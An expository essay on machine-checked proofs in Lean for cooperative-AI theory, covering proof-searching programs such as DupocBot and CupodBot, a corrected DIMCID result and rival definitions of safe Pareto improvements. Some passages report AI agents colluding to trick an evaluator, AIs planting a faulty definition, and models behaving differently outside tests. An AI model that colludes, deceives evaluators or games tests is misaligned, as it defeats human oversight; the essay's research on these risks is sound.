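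A researcher can also write a **second formulation** and prove that it is equivalent to the first. Kappelmann and colleagues proved on paper that their definition of a correct printout, which requires only that the most general reading of the printed text be unique, is equivalent to a stricter definition that allows only one reading of any kind. This answers a possible objection that their definition was too weak. Such a proof catches a slip that affects one version but not the other. If the same person or model wrote both versions under the same misunderstanding, the versions will be equivalent and both wrong.

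Finally, somebody can compare the formal statements with the informal ones and have others **re-check a random sample** of the comparisons. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose this as a way to find out whether AI reviewers already do better than people. A sample measures how often reviewers go wrong but is a poor way to find a rare error. Suppose a second reviewer re-checks 50 of a library's 1,000 statements and finds nothing wrong. Even with an error rate of 6%, this would happen about one time in twenty. If an AI has planted a single bad definition, the sample will miss it 95% of the time. To guard against deliberate deception, people need to read every definition that the important theorems depend on.

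Asking several AI systems instead of one whether a translation into formal language is faithful helps less than it seems to. Their agreement is some evidence, since systems with different weaknesses would sometimes catch each other's mistakes. Eigner and colleagues go too far when they hold that it is never evidence because two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. But Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that it was worth about two independent votes. According to Eigner and colleagues, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful, though an AI could still judge most actual statements correctly.

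### Are machine-checked proofs certified noise?

In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, only some of them with machine-checked proofs. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, respond that a perfect proof of a misread problem is "noise masquerading as certainty", and that mathematicians must now spend days working out whether the AI understood each question. They also ask who checks the definitions, using the example of Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a polyhedron. Euler had no exact definition of a polyhedron. V − E + F is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside, and mathematicians needed another hundred years to settle on a definition that excludes both.

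The usual reply is that checking a statement takes far less work than checking its proof, because a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter. Fermat's last theorem is an extreme case. According to Clason and colleagues, its formal statement unfolds to four lines of definitions, while the AI-written proof used tens of thousands of intermediate theorems. For CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, the proof takes about 32,000 lines and the definitions of the programming languages involved take about 4,000 (Donaldson 2026).

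This reply is right about single theorems that rest on familiar definitions. It is weaker for a new theory, where each definition has to be compared with what its author meant. Clason and colleagues' library has 51 theorems stated in Lean, and the researchers themselves had reviewed 25 of them by November 2026. Short statements can also be hard to read. The faulty lemma about dimensions takes three or four lines, but to see the error a reader has to know what one library function returns for infinite-dimensional spaces. Many definitions in cooperative-AI theory are new, so the reply is weaker there than it is for Fermat's Last Theorem.

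Even so, "noise" is the wrong word for a checked proof whose statement somebody has read carefully. The example of Euler's formula also partly supports proof checking. If the definition of polyhedron is broad enough to include picture frames, the formula is false, and no sound checker would accept a proof of it. But a checker would accept a proof that used too narrow a definition, such as one that admitted only cubes. DeMillo and Lipton have a stronger argument about volume, since a laboratory can publish certified statements faster than anyone can read them.

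Nearly all these tests check fidelity. If a researcher wanted to study harmless programs exactly as defined above, the formal statement would be faithful, and re-reading it would reveal no mismatch. Some tests can also reveal problems in a faithful statement. The assumption in the textbook theorem was copied faithfully into Lean, and the search for an example exposed a flaw in the book itself. Similarly, changing the payoffs would show that harmless programs cooperate whatever cooperation is worth to them. Tests can detect both problems because each shows up as a mathematical fact.

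Other inadequacies can't be detected this way. The CliqueBot theorem, for example, assumes that programs can read each other perfectly. Programs that meet this condition exist, the theorem gives sensible results in small cases, and its conclusion fails, as it should, when one adds a large enough reward for defecting. None of this shows whether AI developers will let rival systems read their code. Even researchers who agree on the concept they want to formalize can disagree about which definition captures it, as they do over safe Pareto improvements.

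## Machine-checked results about programs that read each other's code

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so adding a comment to one copy ends the cooperation. A more robust program would predict its opponent's actions regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Open-source game theory studies programs that make such predictions by proving theorems about each other's code. In 2026, researchers formalized large parts of the theory in Lean, in some cases with AI writing most of the proofs. One result answers a question from 2022, and the answer depends heavily on definitions that Lean takes as given.

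### A program that looks for a proof

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. In pseudocode:

```
DupocBot(k), facing an opponent:
    search for a proof, at most k symbols long, that
        the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)
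    if there is one:  cooperate
    otherwise:        defect
```

The number k is the maximum length, in symbols, of the proofs DupocBot searches for. The proof has to be in a fixed formal system, such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can express facts about programs because one can code any program as a number. The simplest search tries every string of up to k symbols in alphabetical order. This would take far too long in practice, but it always ends, so DupocBot always acts.

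CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Suppose its opponent always defects. If CupodBot can only search proofs of up to 10 symbols, it finds none, because even this obvious fact needs a longer proof, so it cooperates and gets 0 points. If it can search proofs of up to a billion symbols, it finds one and defects.

If the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences, nobody can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and the opponent then does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a player facing DupocBot can therefore never get the 4 points for defecting against a cooperator. If two DupocBots cooperate, each player gets 3 points and neither can gain by submitting another program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

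### Why two copies cooperate

Both programs cooperate, provided that k is large enough. This is not obvious, because the first copy cooperates if it can prove that the second will, which depends on whether the second can prove that the first will, and so on. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the programs would do. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% of them expected the searches to run out without finding a proof and both programs to defect.

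The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Whenever a formal system can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true" for a sentence p, it can also prove p.

Let p be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". Reading the code is enough to establish Löb's condition: if p has a proof within the budget, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p true. Löb's theorem then gives p. The argument behind the theorem has five steps, leaving the budget aside for now:

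1. Construct a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, then p". Logicians have known how to build sentences that refer to themselves since Kurt Gödel's work in 1931.
2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ itself gives a proof of p.
3. If p has a proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so p is true. Together with step 2, this shows that if Ψ has a proof, then p.
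4. That is exactly what Ψ means, so steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of Ψ.
5. Ψ therefore has a proof, and p follows by step 3. Since one can write all of this in the formal system, it is a proof of p for DupocBot to find.

The proof also has to fit within the budget. Critch's version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that it does once the budget is large enough. Writing the number k takes only about log k symbols, so the proof grows much more slowly than the budget.

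The same argument can't show that the copies defect, because DupocBot ignores proofs of defection. CupodBot acts on them, so two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks more likely to cooperate than DupocBot.

The two programs do not have to be identical, which removes the main weakness of CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues proved a similar result for FairBot, which is DupocBot without a limit on the length of proofs. When two differently written FairBots meet, a proof that either one cooperates makes the other cooperate. A proof that both cooperate would therefore make both cooperate, and Löb's theorem shows that they do. This works even if the two are in different programming languages and, under mild conditions, if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

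### Who wrote the Lean proofs

A. M. Berns's Lean library ModalAgents (2026) covers FairBot and related programs. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the library puts no limit on proof length, so it describes programs that no real computer could run.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers nine programs with limited budgets. It has one theorem for the outcome of each of the 45 pairings, including each program against itself. People wrote the original proofs by hand. An AI pipeline that turns ordinary-language descriptions of strategies into theorems with proofs that Lean accepts then proved 40 of the 45 again on its own. That is a good result, though people had already established that all 45 theorems were true and provable. It also gives little evidence about whether the formal programs match the strategies described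 in words.

Duclaux and colleagues delegated much more of the work to AI. Their project has about 159,000 lines of Lean and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the Lean code over about two months. Some proofs of the outcomes between pairs of programs were written by hand and others by an AI agent.

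The researchers also used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to check mathematical arguments, comment on methods and experimental design, find and summarize literature, write other code, make figures and help write the paper. They say they did not use AI to propose or refine hypotheses, interpret the experiments or set the research direction.

Roughly, people do the framing and AI does the proofs, but the boundary is blurred. Agents may have written the Lean text of some definitions that people designed. A model that summarizes the literature or comments on an experiment's design also influences the framing to some extent.

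Someone still has to read the definitions, no matter who wrote them. The whole project depends on ten of them, which the researchers restate in a single file, so a reader can skip most of the code. Those ten build on *Foundation*, a Lean library of mathematical logic that includes Gödel's incompleteness theorems, so a reader also relies on that library's definition of a proof.

About 96,000 of the lines, which few people would want to write by hand, prove that the formal system can verify its own proofs in a limited space. The argument for two DupocBots requires this. Critch and colleagues assumed that verifying a proof takes at most a fixed multiple of its length. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a weaker limit for their own system, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough for the argument.

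Other Lean projects on games also depend on something Lean does not check. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* studies agents that cannot read each other's code. They play Stag Hunts, games in which everyone does best if all cooperate but a lone cooperator does badly, so defecting is the safe choice. Each agent declares its action through a wrapper that makes the declaration binding. Lean confirms that, if declarations are truthful, declaring cooperation is never worse than declaring defection and is sometimes better.

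*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a wrapper of this kind with an automatic test that fails if any of 56 definitions and theorems starts to depend on a new axiom. The test cannot detect whether real declarations are false, because truthfulness is a condition of the theorem, not an axiom. The code does include one example that meets the condition and one that fails it, so the condition is at least not vacuous.

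In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), an untrusted Python program proposes equilibria for a trading card game, and Lean certifies them using win rates stored as exact fractions. Lean would reject a statement with a mistyped number only if the error made the statement false, so the paper's claim that any mistyped number would lead to rejection is too strong.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues left ten problems open. The third asks what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same large budget. They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Each program looks for one sentence: DupocBot for "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot", and CupodBot for "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". There are four possibilities:

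| DupocBot finds its proof | CupodBot finds its proof | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | cooperates | defects |
| yes | no | cooperates | cooperates |
| no | yes | defects | defects |
| no | no | defects | cooperates |

Soundness rules out the first row, since DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, although CupodBot defects. The middle rows are harder to exclude. Critch and colleagues warned against arguing from the programs' symmetry that their searches must succeed or fail together, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker that the programs use.

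Duclaux and colleagues made the argument work by building a formal system, S, in which the exchange is harmless. S is Peano Arithmetic with an extra symbol for each of the two actions and an extra axiom. The axiom states that one of "cooperate" and "defect" is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which.

Exchanging the two action symbols throughout any proof in S gives a valid proof of the original conclusion with the symbols exchanged. The rules of logic apply to both symbols in the same way, the axioms of Peano Arithmetic mention neither action, and the extra axiom becomes its mirror image, which is also an axiom of S. The new proof has the same length because length is the number of symbols.

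Making the same exchange in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, and the sentence that DupocBot looks for becomes the one that CupodBot looks for. The one obstacle is that sentences in S refer to programs by their code numbers, which do not change when the action symbols are exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore defined program names that contain the action symbols, so that the exchange turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

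If either sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, so does the other. This excludes the middle rows of the table and leaves the last one, in which DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, DupocBot gets 4 points and CupodBot gets 0. Both sentences are true, but neither program can prove its own sentence within the budget. The theorem holds for every k, and Lean's kernel accepts the proof.

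### How much depends on the formal system

Critch and colleagues listed four requirements for the formal system instead of choosing a specific one: it can express every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, use abbreviations, and verify a proof in time at most a fixed multiple of the proof's length. The list does not include any symmetry between the actions. Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem for S. They state this in the body of their paper, but in the abstract they say only that they resolve an open problem. They do not show that S meets the fourth requirement, because they replaced it with the weaker limit.

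The outcome would be the same without the mirror-image axiom, which follows from the original axiom in a step or two because "A or B" means the same as "B or A". Without it, exchanging the actions could make a proof slightly longer and push it over budget, but this cannot make one search succeed while the other fails. Suppose that DupocBot found a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Exchanging the actions would turn it into a proof, perhaps over budget, that DupocBot defects. S proves only true sentences, however long the proofs are, so DupocBot would defect. But finding the first proof makes DupocBot cooperate. This is a contradiction, so DupocBot finds no such proof. The same reasoning shows that CupodBot finds no proof either.

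The proof depends on S leaving open which action is 0. Most programmers would set "cooperate" to 0 and "defect" to 1. If S did this, the exchange would turn a true axiom into a false one, and the argument would fail.

The answer would probably be the same, at least if the programs could search without limit, as FairBot does. To prove that CupodBot cooperates, DupocBot would have to prove that CupodBot's search fails. A system that contains a contradiction proves everything, so proving that the search fails would also prove that the system has no contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent system of this kind. CupodBot faces the same obstacle. With limited budgets the question is harder, because a system can prove that it has no *short* contradiction. How long such a proof has to be is an open problem, which also leaves 9 of the 78 pairings in Duclaux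 and colleagues' library of twelve programs undecided, even in S.

The theorem also assumes that both programs have the same budget, and dropping this assumption changes the answer even in S. Suppose that CupodBot's budget is 1,000 symbols and DupocBot's is a number with a million digits. A proof about this DupocBot has to contain that number in full, so no such proof fits into 1,000 symbols, and CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot has enough room for a proof that goes through every string of up to 1,000 symbols and shows that none of them is what CupodBot is looking for. It finds this proof and also cooperates. The same argument with cooperation and defection exchanged shows that both programs defect if the budgets are swapped.

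A designer who expected the published outcome could therefore be wrong just because one side had more computing power. The theorem is still correct, because it assumes that both programs have the same k. Cooperation between two FairBots is more robust, since it survives even some differences between the formal systems they use.

### A published answer that was wrong

Duclaux and colleagues also refuted an example in Critch and colleagues' paper about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues asked what DIMCID does against a program that always cooperates, marked the question as easy, and answered in a footnote that both cooperate.

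In formal logic, an if-then sentence is true whenever its first part is false. So if DIMCID defects, the sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whatever the opponent does. DIMCID searches for a proof of that sentence and defects if it finds one. A proof that DIMCID defects can be extended in a few steps to the proof it searches for, so Löb's theorem applies. With a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every program, including one that always cooperates.

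The published answer is easy to believe because people rarely use "if" in the logician's sense. If the sentence is read as a claim about what DIMCID's cooperation would lead to, it is plainly false for an opponent that never defects, but the formal program does not use that reading. Lean would have rejected a proof of the footnote if somebody had tried to formalize one. The correction also solved the sixth open problem, about DupocBot against DIMCID. Since DIMCID always defects, DupocBot can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, and both defect.

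### Cooperation or collusion

Critch and colleagues treat mutual cooperation as the goal. They suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings to each other should first adopt policies like DupocBot's, so that openness leads to cooperation. Institutions with policies like CupodBot's might start to defect once they understood each other well enough.

Duclaux and colleagues prove the same theorem about two DupocBots, but they have in mind AIs that are supposed to report one another, so they treat its outcome as collusion. Someone who accepts this reading should prefer CupodBots, since two of them with large budgets report each other.

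No theorem about these programs can show which reading is right. The programs never refer to payoffs, and in S, swapping the two actions in any correct result about outcomes gives another correct result. Whether cooperation is good depends largely on how it affects other people, but the Prisoner's Dilemma includes only the two players' payoffs.

The interpretation also affects what researchers study next. Duclaux and colleagues studied how much AIs can know about one another before they collude, whereas somebody who wants cooperation might look for ways to make programs easier to read. In their model of partial transparency, a program sees a list of programs that its opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code. It cooperates if the programs on the list that it would cooperate with have a high enough total probability. They call this minimum total the program's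 caution. The level of transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

They applied this to eight programs and simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. With a caution of 0.8 and lists that confuse programs that act alike, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. The threshold is 0.57 when the lists instead confuse programs with similar code. With a caution of 1, only complete transparency produces cooperation.

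They also proved that partial information is useless for sustaining cooperation if each player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent learns. The equilibria in which each player picks a single program then have the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For example, an AI whose opponent has seen only its behaviour on a set of test questions can behave differently everywhere else.

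The exact thresholds depend on modelling choices. Two pairings among the eight programs are undecided, and the main results assume that DupocBot fails to find the proof it needs in each of them. Under that assumption, all populations reach full cooperation at complete transparency. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% do, and cooperation under partial transparency no longer has a single threshold, because cooperative equilibria appear in some ranges of low transparency as well as when transparency is high. Adding two programs designed to defect against specific opponents lowers the share at complete transparency from 100% to 97.5%. High transparency still permits collusion across these variations, but more transparency does not always mean more collusion.

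Applying these results to real AI systems assumes that each AI has something to gain by reporting the other. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that in 2026 AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. This behavior looks at least as much like a team with a shared goal as like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that share a goal have no dilemma to overcome, so keeping them from reading each other's code would not remove their reason to collude, though it might make coordination harder.

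## Competing definitions of safe Pareto improvements

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious improvement to aim for. Bargaining is harder, because several outcomes may be better for everyone than a fight and the parties disagree about which to settle on. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) makes a failure to agree less costly without deciding who should give way. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives a general definition. Let p be a list of the programs that the agents would originally use, and let P be the set of all such lists under consideration. An SPI is a transformation f such that, for every p in P and every agent i,

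uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p),

where uᵢ is agent i's payoff.

Once somebody has specified P, f and the payoffs, Lean can check a proof that this condition holds. But researchers have specified them in at least three ways, and they still disagree about what else must be true before an agent would want to use an SPI. None of the disputes below arises from an invalid proof.

### The Demand Game

The standard example comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

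| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each government leaves the choice to a delegate, Alice or Bob, whose judgment it trusts more than its own. Both armed options strictly dominate both unarmed ones: they give a higher payoff whatever the other country does. The delegates will therefore raise armies, so only the four cells at the top left remain. In those cells, each country wants to demand if the other refrains and refrain if the other demands. Even excellent strategists may fail to settle on the same equilibrium, and if both countries demand, they fight a war and each loses 3.

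The SPI is a joint instruction to the delegates. They may choose only between the two unarmed options, and they must treat a pair of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each country, although it is really worth 1. The delegates now face the same four pairs of numbers as in the armed game. If they play the new game as they would have played the old one, every outcome keeps its real payoffs except war, which is replaced by a pair of unarmed demands. In the armed game's symmetric equilibrium, each delegate makes a demand with probability 1/4, so war breaks out with probability 1/16. The SPI would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The governments don't need to know these probabilities, because the SPI leaves neither country worse off whatever they are.

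The false payoff is essential. If the delegates used the real payoffs of the unarmed options, each would do better by demanding no matter what the other did, so both would always demand and get 1 each. That would hurt a country whose delegate would otherwise have won the desert unopposed and got 2. Each government must also make its instruction conditional on the other's. If Bobbesia disarmed unconditionally, Aliceland could send an army and get 5.

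Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI strict if some player also has a positive probability of gaining. Both the 2021 draft and the journal version misprint the formula for this condition. It requires the payoff in the new game to exceed itself, so no SPI would count as strict. Lean would have exposed the misprint by rejecting any proof that the Demand Game has a strict SPI. But it would have accepted any theorem that begins "every strict SPI", because such a theorem would be vacuously true.

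Even with the misprint corrected, the meaning of "strict" varies between papers. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), by the same two researchers, requires a strict improvement to be better in every case that its assumptions allow, though it acknowledges that other versions are possible. The SPI above fails this test because it changes nothing if the delegates would have avoided war anyway. A reader who carries a theorem about strict SPIs from one paper to the other could easily get it wrong.

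### Surrogate goals

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) grew out of surrogate goals, an idea for deflecting threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann suggests giving an agent an extra, "meaningless" goal so that others threaten that goal instead of what the agent really values.

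Suppose an AI runs a power grid, and an extortionist might threaten to damage the grid unless the AI pays. The AI's owners make it care about a worthless file as well, so that it is as likely to pay when somebody threatens to erase the file as when somebody makes an equally credible threat to damage the grid. Erasing the file would cost the extortionist 9 and damaging the grid would cost 10, so the extortionist now prefers to threaten the file. If the AI refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the grid keeps running and the extortionist saves 1. Neither side has much reason to change its demands, though the extortionist might ask for slightly more because the threat is cheaper to carry out. The SPI for the Demand Game resembles giving both sides a surrogate goal, since each delegate treats a harmless quarrel as a war.

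The method works only if the extortionist prefers to threaten the file. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the parties usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is, so an extortionist may still threaten the grid. The owners could widen the margin by making the AI respond to a file threat that costs 5 as it would to a grid threat that costs 10. But this would also make extortion cheaper, which may encourage larger demands.

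### Three formalizations

For Oesterheld and Conitzer, an element of P pairs the true game with a way of playing, which assigns an outcome to every game the delegates might face. The governments don't know how their delegates play, but they assume that delegates ignore strictly dominated options and play isomorphic games isomorphically. Two games are isomorphic if relabeling the options and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. The transformation f replaces the true game with a new one and leaves the way of playing unchanged.

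DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, start from programs that read each other, as in the previous section. Their P can be any set of such programs, provided that they always halt against one another. The transformation turns each program into a renegotiation program:

```
Renegotiator(original program), facing an opponent:
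    if the opponent is not a renegotiator:
        act as the original program would
    otherwise:
        work out what the two original programs would do
        if both renegotiators name the same improvement on that:
            play the improvement
        otherwise:
            do what the original program would have done
```

In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share no matter what. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Versions of these AIs that renegotiate make the same demands, which still conflict, but both propose to fight for control without the device. Both avoid the worst outcome without conceding anything. The proof that this is a safe Pareto improvement takes about a line. If both programs use the same rule for choosing improvements, the result is either the original outcome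 or one that is at least as good for both.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives the third formalization. The delegates play a "token game" that has no consequences of its own, for example by writing words on slips of paper. The principals have committed to a rule that translates each result into actions in the real game. An observer can detect a broken commitment by watching what the players do, without inspecting the goals a delegate was given.

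| | What P contains | What f changes |
|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld and Conitzer | the true game, paired with each way of playing that fits the two assumptions | the game that the delegates play |
| DiGiovanni and colleagues | any conditional commitments | each agent's program |
| Sauerberg and Oesterheld | the same as for Oesterheld and Conitzer | the game becomes a token game with a rule for acting on its result |

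Whether something is an SPI can depend on the choice of P. One example is the instruction "always cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions, delegates never choose a dominated option, so by default both defect. Both do better under mutual cooperation, which gives each 3, so the instruction is an SPI. If P contains every pair of programs, it includes one in which one program defects while the other cooperates. The defector gets 4 from that pair but only 3 under the instruction, so the instruction is not an SPI. The two results don't contradict each other, and Lean would accept proofs of both.

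The assumption about isomorphic games matters just as much, because Alice and Bob might demand more often once they know no soldiers will die. Suppose Alice would have demanded and Bob refrained in the armed game, but both demand in the unarmed game. Aliceland then gets 1 instead of 2, so the supposedly safe improvement has harmed it. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem still holds because their P excludes such delegates.

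*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* separates the two kinds of question. A computer can work out which games are safe improvements on others from a list of assumptions about how the games' outcomes correspond, although the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue only that the assumptions are plausible in many settings. DiGiovanni and colleagues don't assume that delegates treat isomorphic games alike, but they do assume that programs can read each other precisely and recognize a renegotiator.

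### The justification gap

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on the default way of playing is better than that default. Oesterheld has pointed out that it is not necessarily better than everything else the players could do, and calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs.

In the Demand Game, Aliceland could publicly order Alice to demand the desert with an army, whatever Bobbesia does. If Bob sees the order and gives way, Aliceland gets 2. The SPI guarantees Aliceland only as much as it would have got by letting Alice play the original game freely, which might be 0. An ambitious government could therefore accept Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof and still issue the order, but if both governments do this, they go to war.

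A proof checker would accept the theorem about the SPI, and it would also accept that the order gives a higher payoff if Bob yields. The problem appears only when someone asks why a government would choose the SPI from among all its options, because the theorem compares just two of them. This is an objection to the theorem's interpretation, and once someone raises it, the counterexample takes only simple arithmetic.

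One way to close the gap, used by DiGiovanni and colleagues, is to make P large enough to contain the alternatives too. The order to Alice then counts as one of the original programs and has a renegotiating version: demand with an army, but if Bobbesia also demands and renegotiates, both countries leave their armies at home. Whatever strategies the two governments are considering, neither does worse if both switch to the renegotiating versions.

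A separate problem remains, which DiGiovanni distinguishes from Oesterheld's. Even if everyone is better off once all have adopted an SPI, a particular agent may not want to adopt it. It may fear that others will bargain harder if it does, or the agents may insist on different SPIs.

### What changes when agents expect an SPI

In 2021, Vojta Kovařík objected that the usual framing is unrealistic because it treats the agents' strategies as if nobody knew about SPIs. People who know that conflict will do less harm may choose more aggressive delegates, and the theorem does not cover that choice.

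Kovařík illustrates this with a merchant's caravan and a band of robbers. By default the robbers attack with weapons and the caravan gives in, which leaves each side with 3. Under the SPI, the robbers come unarmed and the caravan responds as it would to an armed attack. If the caravan gives in, fewer goods get trampled and each side gets 4. If it resists, nobody gets hurt. The merchant decides what to tell the caravan, and the robbers decide whether to accept the SPI (the merchant's payoff comes first):

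| | Robbers refuse the SPI | Robbers accept the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

In each row, accepting the SPI is better for both sides, so the robbers should accept it whatever the caravan does. But a merchant who expects them to accept will order the caravan to resist, because 9 is more than 4. The only equilibrium gives the robbers −1, although they would have had 3 if nobody had invented the SPI, so they would visibly refuse it in advance if they could.

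Few readers will sympathize with the robbers, so Kovařík also considers rangers who keep the forest safe for the caravan. If the rangers can quit and the merchant can stop trading, both leave in equilibrium. Their payoffs are then 1 and 0, although each would have received 3 without the SPI.

Lean would accept a proof that the SPI improves every outcome for a fixed pair of strategies, and a proof that the larger game has the equilibrium Kovařík describes. The two theorems are about different games, and the dispute is over which game resembles the situation AI developers will face. Kovařík challenges what the first model holds fixed and gives an example in which the answer changes. He concludes only that SPIs won't solve every problem with threats, and that they may still be useful in some cases.

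Oesterheld acknowledges the same difficulty in a passage that DiGiovanni quotes. He considers instructing an AI to manage his resources in 20 years' time, and says it would be a problem if expecting to use surrogate goals changed many of his decisions in the meantime. He proposes adopting surrogate goals first and only then deciding on other commitments. An AI that already cares about the surrogate has something to lose from threats against the surrogate, so it has no reason to make reckless demands. This helps with decisions the AI makes, but less with decisions people make before the AI exists, because a developer who knows that surrogate goals are coming may prefer a tougher AI without consciously deciding to.

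DiGiovanni's agenda describes two conditions that would rule out such effects. Both concern an agent's demands, and both require that the SPI itself leaves those demands unchanged:

- **Participation independence** holds if the agent demands what it would have demanded had its counterpart not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence** holds if the agent demands what it would have demanded had it known in advance that its counterpart would not take part.

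An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose A demands 60% of a contested resource whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that B would stay out. So A's demand depends on A's expectations about B, even though it doesn't change with B's actual choice.

B has reason to be satisfied with participation independence, because it faces a demand for 60% whether or not it accepts the SPI and so gains nothing by refusing. But B could complain that A only demands 60% because A expected B to participate. If B can become known as a refuser before A settles on a demand, it will face a demand for 50% instead. Whether B should insist on foreknowledge independence therefore seems to depend on timing and on how well A can predict B.

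DiGiovanni has no precise argument for the second condition but reports that some SPI researchers consider it important. The condition has a practical advantage for whoever builds A. If B refuses the SPI and demands half, a demand by A for 60% leads to a real conflict that a demand for 50% would have avoided. An AI that meets the condition demands no more from those who refuse the SPI than it would have demanded without the SPI.

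A proof checker cannot settle this dispute, because nobody has yet defined an agent's "demands" precisely for every kind of program. DiGiovanni presents the formal versions of both conditions as provisional. Participation independence is easy to prove in DiGiovanni and colleagues' model if the players use renegotiation programs, because players submit their programs independently and A's choice cannot depend on B's. Lean would readily accept that proof, but the result depends on the order of moves in the model and gives no assurance about AIs that commit themselves one after another.

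### A fallback offer that invites harder bargaining

DiGiovanni and colleagues also studied when each agent, acting alone, would want to renegotiate. Their example is a pair of AI assistants that have to agree on a meeting time:

| Choices | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both choose slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Both choose slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **They choose different slots** | 0 | 0 |

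Each assistant may be confident that the other will yield. If both insist on their favourite slot, no meeting takes place. Simple renegotiators may not help, because one may propose slot 1 as the improvement and the other slot 2. The original disagreement then becomes a disagreement over which SPI to use, which is called the SPI selection problem.

The paper's Algorithm 2 deals with part of this problem. Each program announces a set of outcomes that it would accept in place of the failure, and this set can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. If they don't overlap, the failure stands.

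An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player and at least as good for the other. Slots 1 and 2 are efficient here, and each player's worst payoff in them is 1. The paper's main theorem is that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player does at least as well by adding fallback outcomes to its set. If both do so, neither gets less than its worst efficient payoff. The assistants would at least meet in slot 3, where each gets as much as it would have by giving way completely.

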